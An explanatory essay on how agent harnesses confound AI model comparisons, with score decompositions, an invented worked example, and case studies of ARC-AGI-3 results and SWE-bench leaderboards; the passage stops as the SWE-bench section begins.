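# Comparing AI agents within one harness and across harnesses, and how the harness's author can bias the result

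## What a harness is and what each kind of comparison measures

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, with a language model choosing the steps. The model only takes in and produces text. The harness, which many authors call a "scaffold", is the ordinary software around the model that does the rest. It assembles the text the model receives, runs the commands the model requests, manages what stays in the model's memory and ends the run. A model's native harness is one written by the company that made the model, such as Anthropic's Claude Code for its Claude models or OpenAI's Codex for its GPT models. A third-party harness is written by someone who made none of the models under comparison.

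Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a check on the result, and usually report a pass rate: the share of tasks that the agent solved, with one attempt at each. Leaderboards tend to print that number next to the name of a model, although no model produces it alone. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. (The same post keeps the agent harness apart from the "evaluation harness", the infrastructure that hands out the tasks, records the runs and grades them. Two agents can share an evaluation harness while their agent harnesses have nothing in common.)

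Anyone comparing two models can either run both in the same harness on the same tasks (a within-harness comparison) or compare scores that came from different harnesses (a between-harness comparison). The two methods measure different quantities because the harness controls much of a run.

### One coding task, step by step

Suppose an agent has to fix a Python project's date parser, which crashes on 29 February. The benchmark supplies the code, a paragraph of instructions and some tests that the agent cannot see. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's harness handles such tasks.

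The run starts with a prompt, and the benchmark's task description is a small part of it. Before the task description, Codex adds general instructions, tool definitions, a message about file permissions, any notes the user keeps for the project, and the current folder and shell. Some of this text depends on the model, because OpenAI ships Codex with instruction files for particular models, including GPT-5.2-Codex.

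The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool, such as a shell command that prints the parser's source file. The model chooses the command, but the harness's author decided beforehand that there would be a shell, how a request for it must look, and what happens to a request in the wrong format. These choices vary a good deal between harnesses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built three harnesses for an experiment in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. The barest offered the model every tool, each with a wordy description, and the other two offered a short list of tools relevant to the task.

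Codex then runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model keeps nothing between calls, so it can use information from earlier steps only if the harness sends it again.

After dozens of commands, the prompt approaches the limit of the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process in one call, measured in tokens (word fragments). Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items once the token count passes a threshold. Zhang and colleagues' simplest harness kept every step, up to about 200,000 tokens. Their fuller harnesses had a limit of 32,000 tokens, summarised the older steps and searched them for the five most relevant entries. If a summary omits the name of the failing test, the model has to find it again.

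If a test command timed out, the simplest harness did not retry it. The fuller harnesses tried up to three times, waiting longer each time. The most elaborate one could also roll the run back by up to three checkpoints when it detected a problem such as the same action repeating in a loop.

In Codex, the turn ends when the model sends a message with no tool request. Evaluators add other limits, but not every harness supports the same ones. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) capped two open-source harnesses, Goose and OpenHands-SDK, at 40 turns. OpenCode, also open-source, offered no such setting through their test software, so only a 15-minute time limit could stop it. An agent that needs 45 turns to fix a parser would fail in Goose but may well pass in OpenCode with the same model.

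Very little of this belongs to the model. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, make the division exact. They define a harness h as three procedures, C, U and T. At step t the run has a state s(t), which holds the history, the files, the plan and the remaining budget. Until the stopping rule T ends the run, three operations repeat:

- C builds the context: c(t) = C(s(t))
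- the model m draws a response from its distribution: a(t) ~ π_m( · | c(t))
- U carries out the action in the task x, collects the observation o(t) and updates the state: (o(t), s(t+1)) ~ U( · | s(t), a(t); x)

The model appears in the middle line only. (Strictly, it can turn up inside U as well, when the harness has it summarise the history.)

### Splitting a score into parts

Suppose now that somebody runs every model in every harness on the same tasks, which is a crossed design. Wang and colleagues split the score y of a model m in a harness h like this:

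y(m,h) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m,h) + ε

- μ is the average of all the scores in the experiment.
- α(m) is the model's average over all the harnesses, minus μ. It is positive for a model that does well in general.
- β(h) is the harness's average over all the models, minus μ. It is positive for a harness that tends to lift whatever model it runs.
- γ(m,h) is the interaction, or fit: what remains of the pair's average score after μ, α and β. It is positive when the model does better in this harness than the two averages would predict.
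- ε is chance, the distance between one run and the average of repeated runs of the same pair.

Chance can change scores a lot on small benchmarks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test on 15 customer-service tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.733 in one run and 0.867 in a complete rerun with identical settings, a difference of two tasks. Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by only one task in the same configuration.

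Fit is the less obvious term, and experiments by Wang and colleagues show where it can come from. They built a test harness whose parts they could switch off one at a time, including a planning tool that kept a list of finished and unfinished steps in front of the model. When they removed this tool on browser tasks, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, lost practically all of its score, a drop of 0.18, and the median length of its runs fell from 176.5 turns to 63. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, showed no clear change from its score of 0.44. There were only three runs per condition, so the exact sizes deserve some caution. In another test, they hid the tools behind a search function. The models found the right tool but called it directly by name, and the harness rejected these calls because they needed a different wrapper. Qwen did this in 95 of 96 runs on calculation tasks,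 and it reached the same score as before but used three times as many tokens.

With these terms in hand, take model A in harness h₁ and model B in harness h₂, and subtract. The overall average μ cancels:

y(A,h₁) − y(B,h₂) = [α(A) − α(B)] + [β(h₁) − β(h₂)] + [γ(A,h₁) − γ(B,h₂)] + noise

The brackets hold the difference between the models, the difference between the harnesses and the difference in fit. Two scores give one number on the left and cannot say how it divides among the three brackets on the right. Statisticians call this confounding: two causes change together, so nobody can credit the result to either of them. If both models run in the same harness h, the subtraction gives

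y(A,h) − y(B,h) = [α(A) − α(B)] + [γ(A,h) − γ(B,h)] + noise

and β has gone, because both scores contained it. This is the whole case for a fixed harness, and it is a good one. Vats and Golev put it as a rule: model-to-model comparison is valid when the harness is fixed, and mixes up the two influences when it varies. The rule is slightly too generous, since γ survives the subtraction. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, make the distinction that matters for leaderboards. A harness that shifts every model by the same amount cannot change their order. A harness that suits some models better than others can.

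Adding tasks to a benchmark averages out chance, but not the fit between a model and a harness, which remains in every run. Hardy and colleagues estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a ranking of models would hold up with different tasks and harnesses. Their estimate for the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web is 0.148, and infinitely many more tasks of the same kind would raise it to 0.153. Adding harnesses does help, because a model's good and bad fits begin to average out.

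The formula is only a way of describing scores, since any complete table of them can be split up this way, and α and β are averages over whichever models and harnesses someone chose to include. It also works in percentage points, and a harness that adds 10 points to a model scoring 50 cannot add 10 to one scoring 95. Near the ends of the scale, some of what appears as fit is therefore just lack of room to rise or fall, which is one reason to use log-odds instead of raw percentages, as Hardy and colleagues do.

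Whether two agents run in "the same harness" is a matter of degree. When Wang and colleagues swap harnesses, they hold constant the tasks, the exact model version, the software that serves it, the context window and the time limit. They count prompts, tool formats and retry rules as part of the harness. This division is sensible, but it is harder to apply to a harness like Codex, where two GPT models may run with different instructions.

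### Two invented models in three harnesses

The pass rates below, in percent, are invented to show how the two comparisons differ, and they include no random variation.

| Harness | Model A | Model B | Average | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's native harness | 70 | 60 | 65 | A by 10 |
| B's native harness | 59 | 66 | 62.5 | B by 7 |
| Third-party harness | 58 | 61 | 59.5 | B by 3 |
| Average | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.3 | tie |

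If each company runs its own model in its own harness, the companies publish scores of 70 for A and 66 for B, so A leads by 4. If a tester runs both models in the third-party harness, A scores 58 and B scores 61, so B leads by 3. The lead changes without anyone making a mistake or cheating. Averaged over all three harnesses, both models score 62.3, so the difference in α is zero and neither lead comes from a general difference between the models.

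When A and B each run in their native harness, A leads by 4 points. The difference between the harnesses accounts for 2.5 of those points, because A's averages 65 and B's averages 62.5. The other 1.5 come from fit, because A scores 5 points more in its own harness than the formula predicts from the averages, while B scores 3.5 more in its own. B's 3-point lead in the third-party harness comes entirely from fit, with B 1.5 points above its prediction and A 1.5 below.

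Now suppose that A's maker, wanting to be fair, runs both models in A's native harness. This within-harness comparison eliminates β, yet A leads by 10, which is further from the tie than its lead of 4 in the cross-harness comparison. Using one harness removed 2.5 points of error but raised the part due to fit from 1.5 points to 10. When each model ran in its native harness, both fit well and the two advantages largely cancelled. In A's harness, A keeps its advantage and B runs with tools and prompts that suit it badly. B's maker could run the same test in B's harness and report, just as accurately, that B leads by 7.

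Using the same harness for every model removes one source of error, but if one of the competing companies wrote that harness, it can still favour that company's models, sometimes by more than the error it removed. The bias may be smaller in practice, but its direction is fairly predictable, because a company develops its harness around its own models. OpenAI, for example, writes Codex instructions for particular GPT models and has much less reason to do the same for a competitor's.

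A third-party harness avoids that problem but isn't neutral, because its author may have developed it using one of the models being compared. Zhang and colleagues consider it valid to compare models either in a single shared harness or by deliberately varying the harness, but they concede that any standard harness includes design choices that interact with the models. The tie at 62.3 also depends on the choice of harnesses. It is an equally weighted average over these three, and without B's native harness, A leads by 64 to 60.5.

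Someone who runs or publishes a comparison has a harness author's conflict of interest if they have a financial or reputational stake in how one of the harnesses performs. They can have this conflict even if they behave impeccably. Confounding is a different problem, which comes from the experiment's design and would be there even if someone with no stake ran it. A's maker has a conflict of interest when it publishes the lead of 10, even though that comparison doesn't confound model with harness. Third-party authors can also have a conflict of interest if they sell the harness or have their names on it.

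A post on benchmarking in the newsletter of Epoch AI, an organisation that runs and collates benchmarks, discloses a related stake. The post tests how scores vary with the service used to reach a model. A note at the end says that OpenRouter, one such service, paid for the credits and that the writers kept full editorial control. This disclosure lets readers decide how much to discount the results.

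### Which comparison answers which question

A's lead of 4 may mislead readers, depending on whether they want to know which model is better under equal conditions, which product is better as sold, or what a model can do at its best.

Comparing models under equal conditions means running them in the same harness. The Epoch AI post holds that a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple one for coding tasks, is "usually enough" for this, and it warns that customising the harness for each model makes direct comparison difficult. Hardy and colleagues also want the same models run in several harnesses, with a report of how much the conclusions change. The invented table supports them. B is 3 points better in the third-party harness, but the results from all three harnesses show more accurately that the models are level on average and that their order depends on the harness.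 The exception is a developer who already has a harness and needs a model for it. That developer should run the candidates in that harness and choose the best one, because how well a model fits the harness affects the performance the developer will get.

The right way to compare products as sold is across harnesses, with each model in the harness its maker supplies. The buyer gets both parts, so the terms that distorted the model comparison are now part of what is being measured, and A's lead of 4 is the correct answer. As Hardy and colleagues explain, the compatibility of a model and a harness is signal for somebody choosing a system and error for somebody ranking models. Across nine benchmarks in their data, rankings of complete systems had a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models had a reliability between 0.15 and 0.84.

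A buyer should consider token use as well as pass rate. In the study by Vats and Golev, changing the harness around a given model moved its pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, and most of those differences were too small to distinguish from chance on 50 tasks. The number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to about 40, with OpenCode using the most and Goose the fewest.

Zhang and colleagues argue that readers of a table that claims to rank models are trying to learn about models, and that an undisclosed harness prevents this. They accept that people only ever use complete agents in deployment, but reject this as an objection to isolating the model in an evaluation. Their argument seems right, though the objection does show that a ranking of models needs a purpose, because a model can't do tasks on its own.

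A model's best performance is the highest score it can get in any harness. In the invented table, that is 70 for A and 66 for B. These match the product scores only because each model does best in its own maker's harness, and a third party can write a better harness for a model than its maker did. The Epoch AI post advises using leading products such as Claude Code to measure best performance, which is a reasonable place to start. The measured score is always a lower bound, because nobody has tried every harness.

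Agents' best scores are a poor basis for a ranking, since their makers may have put different amounts of effort into reaching them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that companies' own scores are 2–4% higher than the best open-source results for models of the same generation. It attributes the difference to prompt design, choosing among several candidate answers and using more computing power. If A's maker tried fifty versions of its harness on the benchmark and B's maker tried two, A's best score will tend to be higher for that reason alone. Some of the gain may also not carry over to other tasks, because the harness's author can learn the benchmark's particular tasks over fifty rounds of adjustment.

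## How GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation ran OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses on the same 55 puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other. Because the model and games were the same, almost all of the 37.2-point difference is due to the harness. Vats and Golev found a much smaller harness effect, 8 points, on coding tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 result followed a summer of argument about how much memory a harness should give a model.

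### The games and the score

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, released the benchmark in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced it and describes each game as a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to find them by trying things out. The first level of a game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

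ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, which it calls "semi-private" because it has to send them to the companies' servers. It keeps the other 55 for its competition.

The score is not a pass rate. For each level that an agent finishes, ARC Prize compares the agent's number of actions, a, with the number that a roughly median first-time human player needed, h:

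level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1% for the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so time spent thinking does not lower the score. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels finished, and the benchmark score is the average over the games. In a five-level game, an agent that finishes only the first three levels, at human pace, gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions as the human on those levels, it gets 10%. ARC Prize also stops an agent that uses five times the human number of actions on a level, and all later levels then score zero.

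A model that forgets a rule has to repeat its experiments, and the formula squares the penalty for the extra moves. The model may also reach the cut-off before the later levels, which carry the most weight. A harness that changes a model's memory can therefore change this score more than it would change an ordinary pass rate.

A score of 100% is also well above the average for human testers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

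### Why ARC Prize kept the harness bare

ARC Prize announced that its official leaderboard would use no harness. In practice, this meant a minimal harness that gave every model the same prompt and no tools, and included nothing designed for these games. ARC Prize later named this the Standard harness.

ARC Prize's reason was that a harness can contain its author's solution to the problem. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without help and 97.1% in a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize also released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that a perfect public score does not require intelligence.

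These results are good evidence against trusting harnesses built with the games in mind, but much weaker evidence against general memory features. A harness that gives a model back its own earlier thoughts adds only what the model produced itself, unlike one that replays human moves and so supplies the answers.

The bare harness also suited some models better than others, although all of them received the same prompt. This is a very simple case of the interaction term from the formula. The original prompt told models that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn, which hinted that they should write notes. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a thread of 1 June, reported that the GPT and Gemini models had not acted on this hint. They replied with only a command such as "ACTION1", leaving no notes for the next turn, while other models wrote out their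 reasoning. ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to invite notes explicitly. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because it estimated that this would cost $40,000, so leaderboard scores from before and after June come from slightly different harnesses.

### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from early July, scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard, then the record. On 24 July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes the result to strong logical reasoning and adds that the short testing window allowed a run only at High reasoning effort. Reasoning effort controls how much a model thinks before it replies, and Sol's score came from the higher Max setting.

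The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* questions what the jump means, because Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format had become public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 only tied with two other models, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. This doesn't show that Anthropic trained for the benchmark, but a bare harness can't rule that out, since it can only keep special preparation out of the software around the model.

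OpenAI published its reply on 29 July. Its staff had watched Sol spend a long time on each move and make little progress, and they traced much of this to how the harness handled memory.

Suppose a model works out that two blocks mirror each other around column 31, as ARC Prize observed Opus 4.8 do in one game. It then plans six moves and replies with the first. A model like Sol does this planning in private reasoning, which is text it writes before its visible reply. According to OpenAI, the official harness kept the reply and discarded the reasoning. At the next turn, Sol's input included its previous move and any brief note beside it, but not the plan. Sol had to work out the game again from the grid and could easily reach a different conclusion.

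The harness lost more of the history through rolling truncation, which deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A 64 × 64 grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit is about 42 grids, while Opus 4.8 once spent around 490 moves on a single level. The deleted messages are also the ones from the opening levels, which introduce the game's rules. A model can preserve a rule by copying it into every new reply, but it has to start before the original is deleted.

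OpenAI changed both settings. First, it kept the private reasoning in the conversation, so that at the second move the model would still have the mirror rule and the remaining five moves. The tester's software only has to send the ID of the previous response, and OpenAI's servers restore the reasoning. Second, it replaced truncation with compaction, which Codex also uses to summarise long conversations. A summary may drop the exact position of a block on move 12, but it can preserve the rule that the blocks mirror each other, and it leaves the context less crowded.

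With both settings on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports a score only for the two changes together, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. OpenAI also had a conflict of interest, since it made the model, wrote the new harness and published the comparison five days after a rival had taken the record. However, OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and any developer can turn them on.

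Chollet replied that harnesses should not count if they were built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepted general-purpose settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every API user. He granted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

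The Decoder interprets this as a concession that the official run had put Sol at a disadvantage. It also reports that it is unresolved whether ARC Prize accessed Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, Sol and Opus 5 had unequal memory in the official comparison, even though they nominally shared a harness.

### Which games each score comes from

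The Decoder's article on OpenAI's result compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two figures appear to come from different games. OpenAI states that it used the public set. *Schema* (2026), a paper on another ARC-AGI-3 harness, explains that ARC Prize does not release the other sets for general research, so OpenAI had little choice. Opus 5's figure is a verified score, and ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* assigns verified tests of commercial models to the semi-private set.

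| Score | Model and effort | Harness | Games | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol, max | Standard | Semi-private | ARC Prize |
| 13.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | OpenAI |
| 38.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol, max | OpenAI's, with both settings | Public | OpenAI |
| 30.16% | Claude Opus 5, high | Standard | Semi-private | ARC Prize |
| 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, max | Standard | Semi-private | ARC Prize |
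| 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, high | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | ARC Prize |

Sol scored 5.5 points higher on the public games in the Standard harness. Comparing Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.16% therefore cannot establish that Sol is better, because the two results differ in model, harness, games and reasoning effort. A fair test would need to run Opus 5 on the public games with Anthropic's own memory features switched on.

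Adding or subtracting a few points can't correct for the difference in games, either. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones. The scores above are consistent with this, as are Opus 4.8's scores of 4.9% on the public set and roughly 1.4% on the semi-private set. But a copy of the ARC Prize testing policy from November 2026 describes the public games as harder, and gives no reason. The gap in difficulty may also vary from model to model.

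### Opus 5 at close to 100%

Two memory settings could triple Sol's score, and a more elaborate harness might raise a score further. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Nvidia built one that took Opus 5 from 30.2% to finishing every level. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from Amazon Web Services' open-source toolkit Strands Agents, then reported 99.95% for the same model.

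The Strands harness writes the current grid to one file and adds it to a log of the whole game in another. Opus 5 can search the log, write and run small programs, and test its ideas before it moves. It then writes a list of moves to a third file, and the harness runs them and logs the results. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. Memory works very differently here than in OpenAI's harness. The model's context can be short because the complete history is on disk and the model looks up the parts it needs.

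Strands Agents concludes that the difference between 30.16% and 99.95% shows how much intelligence goes unused without a harness. The number of games it ran matches the public set, so this comparison also mixes task sets. It also includes the effect of tools that can do part of the work. For example, a model that writes a search program no longer has to find a route by reasoning alone. Nvidia's result presumably comes from the public games too, since outsiders don't have the others. Both companies have an interest in showing that harnesses matter. Strands has published its code and says Nvidia has not.

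The Strands post describes the harness as the same minimal one that developers use in production. That seems fair for the shell and the file tools, but the code around them has the model write its moves in ARC-AGI-3's command format and borrows tools from PRO-LONG, a harness that ARC Prize had worked with on this benchmark. Chollet's rule excludes any harness that contains knowledge of the benchmark's format. The amount of such knowledge here looks small and probably does not explain a rise of nearly 70 points, but the rule is hard to apply because almost any harness that plays the games must specify what a move looks like.

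Bigger claims have weaker support. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports a perfect score for GPT-5.6 on all 183 public levels, in a system where agents learn from one another. In the same system, the cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 after learning from manuals that the GPT-5.6 agent had written. The benchmark is meant to measure how an agent handles a game it is meeting for the first time, and a manual gives the agent knowledge of the game before it plays.

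Tools don't guarantee a high score either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, whose results ARC Prize does not verify by default, includes the foundation's own attempt from May with an agent called OpenClaw. The agent had memory and could run code, but it scored 5.2% on the public games with a model older than Opus 5.

### Astra's twelve scores

When OpenAI launched Astra in early September, ARC Prize published scores for it in the Standard harness and in a new one, the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface in which the model chooses what to write in its visible notes and keeps those notes throughout a game. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's maker designed, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction, the two settings from OpenAI's July post.

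ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort on the semi-private games. The last column is the difference between the two scores.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
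| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

GPT-6 Astra scores higher with the Provider Adapter in every row, and even its lowest score there is 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. Within the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort has little effect on the score. All six scores lie within 3.2 points of one another, and since each comes from a single run, high effort may have scored higher than max by chance. The scores are also so close to 100% that they could hide real differences between the effort levels.

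In the Standard harness, by contrast, effort matters a great deal. One plausible reason is that Astra has to work out much of the game again at each move, and more effort helps it do that. It doesn't have to repeat this work when its earlier reasoning is in its context.

In the Standard harness, Astra scored about twice as high with reasoning off (35.2%) as at low effort (17.5%). ARC Prize offers no explanation, and chance may account for some of the difference. My best guess is that with reasoning off, the model has to do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort some of that thinking moves into private reasoning, which the harness discards. This guess would be too weak to support a conclusion on its own, but the mechanism is familiar from June.

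OpenAI's July post left open which of the two settings accounts for the difference in scores. In the bottom row, reasoning is off, so there should be little or no private reasoning to retain, but the scores still differ by 61.5 points. At that setting, most of the difference probably comes from compaction or from something else in how the two harnesses handle the conversation. Separating the causes would require running Astra with each setting switched on alone.

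The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the higher scores, also cost less to run than the Standard one, by a third at max effort. ARC Prize found that, over the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. Max effort was the cheapest setting in both harnesses, perhaps because a model that understands a game early needs fewer turns.

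One of ARC Prize's main findings is that Astra has surpassed humans in efficiency, though ARC Prize does not conclude that Astra is artificial general intelligence. The efficiency finding applies only to the Provider Adapter, with which Astra at max effort used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Someone who saw only the 62.7% score would have no reason to expect this finding.

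### Taking apart 99.9% against 7.8%

The comparison that spread after the launch set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits to having published it without mentioning that the two scores came from different harnesses. The total difference is 92.1 points, and Astra's own Standard score divides it into two parts:

99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2

The 54.9-point gap is between two models in the Standard harness, both at max effort. The 37.2-point gap is between two runs of Astra, and it comes from changing the harness and lowering the effort from max to high. With effort held at max, changing the harness accounts for 35.9 points.

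It is tempting to call 54.9 points the contribution of the model and 37.2 the contribution of the harness. That would be right only if the new harness helped both models equally. The scores at max effort on the semi-private games leave one cell empty:

| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | missing |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Sol's score in the Provider Adapter is missing. If it were 40%, the harness would add 32.2 points to Sol and 35.9 to Astra, and Astra's lead would be about the same in both harnesses. If it were 90%, Astra's lead would shrink from 54.9 points to 8.6, and most of its apparent progress over Sol would come from a greater ability to work with a poor memory. Sol's 38.3% in OpenAI's harness makes the first case more likely, but that score comes from the public games and from OpenAI's implementation. ARC Prize could settle the question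 by running Sol once in the Provider Adapter.

Even the 54.9 points depend on the Standard harness having stayed the same from July to September. ARC Prize's account of the Astra results mentions no change, but its description of the harness is hard to match exactly with OpenAI's from July. OpenAI described a conversation that lost its oldest messages, including notes, at 175,000 characters, while ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes notes that the model carries through the whole game. Both could describe the same program, since a model can keep a note by repeating it in later messages.

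Sol and Astra may also have had different budgets. The ARC Prize policy caps a run at $10,000, and in June the foundation announced a fixed limit on the cost of each game. All twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000. If the limit ended some of Sol's games early and ARC Prize lifted it for Astra, part of the 54.9-point difference comes from spending. But spending could hardly explain most of a difference this large, and TNW is right that 62.7% against 7.8% is the comparison to use.

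### The same interface or the memory each model was trained with

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it treats every company alike. Testers don't have to decide which special features to allow, and a company can't raise its score by assigning more engineers to its memory system. ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve these games with nothing but its own notes. That ability is reasonable to measure, because a model that writes good notes can cope with software that nobody adapted to it. Astra's notes, which used a compact algebraic shorthand for objects and planned moves, were evidently good enough for it to score 62.7%.

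OpenAI argues that the Standard harness tests its models under conditions that OpenAI's users never encounter. OpenAI trains the models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. Removing that reasoning after each move affects some models more than others, because models differ in how much they write in their visible replies. Giving every model the same interface can therefore still put some at a disadvantage, as the June prompt change had already shown.

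The comparison with people seems to favour OpenAI. ARC Prize's policy is to test people and machines by the same procedure as far as it can, and people remember why they made their last move. A harness that deletes a model's reasoning between moves gives it a handicap that no human tester had. The same argument counts against giving the model tools, since the human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, where it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict patrols' movements, but warns that such results reflect the model and its tools together.

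But OpenAI goes too far when it advises anyone comparing models to use the settings that best match ChatGPT and Codex. That advice works for comparing two GPT models. The equivalent for comparing a GPT model with Claude would be to give each model the memory features its own maker provides. That comparison is useful to someone buying a complete system, but it no longer isolates the effect of the model.

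Part of the disagreement arises because the boundary between model and harness has moved. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper forbade external tools but accepted that a model might use its own tools behind the company's interface, where testers cannot see them. It also predicted that the best harness ideas would move behind that interface, as step-by-step reasoning already had. Retained reasoning and compaction have now done so, and the tester's software does little more than switch them on. By ARC Prize's original reasoning, the 99.9% could almost count as the score of a model without a harness.

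TNW takes the opposite view, that an assembled system earned the 99.9% while the product on sale is a model. But developers who pay for Astra get the memory features through the same interface, as TNW points out, so the system is much closer to the product than TNW's description suggests. The Standard score is still useful to developers who want to use Astra in a harness without those features, and to anyone comparing Astra with a model tested in the same way.

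ARC Prize has decided to publish results from both harnesses with clear labels, which is a good way to handle the dispute. The difference between a model's two scores shows how much the model depends on its maker's way of handling memory.

### Scores since September

By late November 2026, several companies had models that scored close to 100%. ARC Prize's *Results*, an index with one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is at 72.44%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 is at 10.05%.

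The index does not label these scores by harness. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches Astra's Provider Adapter run, and its 7.78% for GPT-5.6 is the old Standard score, so the column mixes the two harnesses. The high scores for Gemini and Claude probably come from provider adapters too, but the figures alone are not enough to confirm it. This matters most for the models in the middle and at the bottom. Fable 5.2 leads Grok 4.7 by almost 88 points, and if the two ran in different harnesses, an unknown and possibly large share of that lead comes from the harnesses. Individual games are unlikely to reveal how much, because, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes, ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results only for the public set. A second column with each model's score in the other harness would show whether Claude and Gemini depend on their makers' memory features as heavily as Astra does.

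## SWE-bench scores from a shared harness and from companies' own harnesses

Coding leaderboards have the same labelling problem as ARC Prize's index. AI companies often quote scores on two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and those scores come from many different harnesses. Estimating a harness effect often requires subtracting one tester's score from another's, and some of the testers sell harnesses.

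### What the tasks ask and who runs them

The original SWE-bench (2023) took its tasks from issues, mostly bug reports and feature requests, in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of an issue and the project's code as it was before developers resolved the issue. It edits the code, and the benchmark runs tests that the agent never saw. Some of these tests failed on the old code, and the others passed. The agent solves the task only if all of them pass after its edits. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how experts reviewed 1,699 of these tasks in 2024 and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

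Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released the harder SWE-bench Pro in 2025, which is graded in the same way. The average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files, according to the company's leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. Human experts write a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task. Pro has 1,865 tasks, and the scores discussed here are for the 731 public ones.

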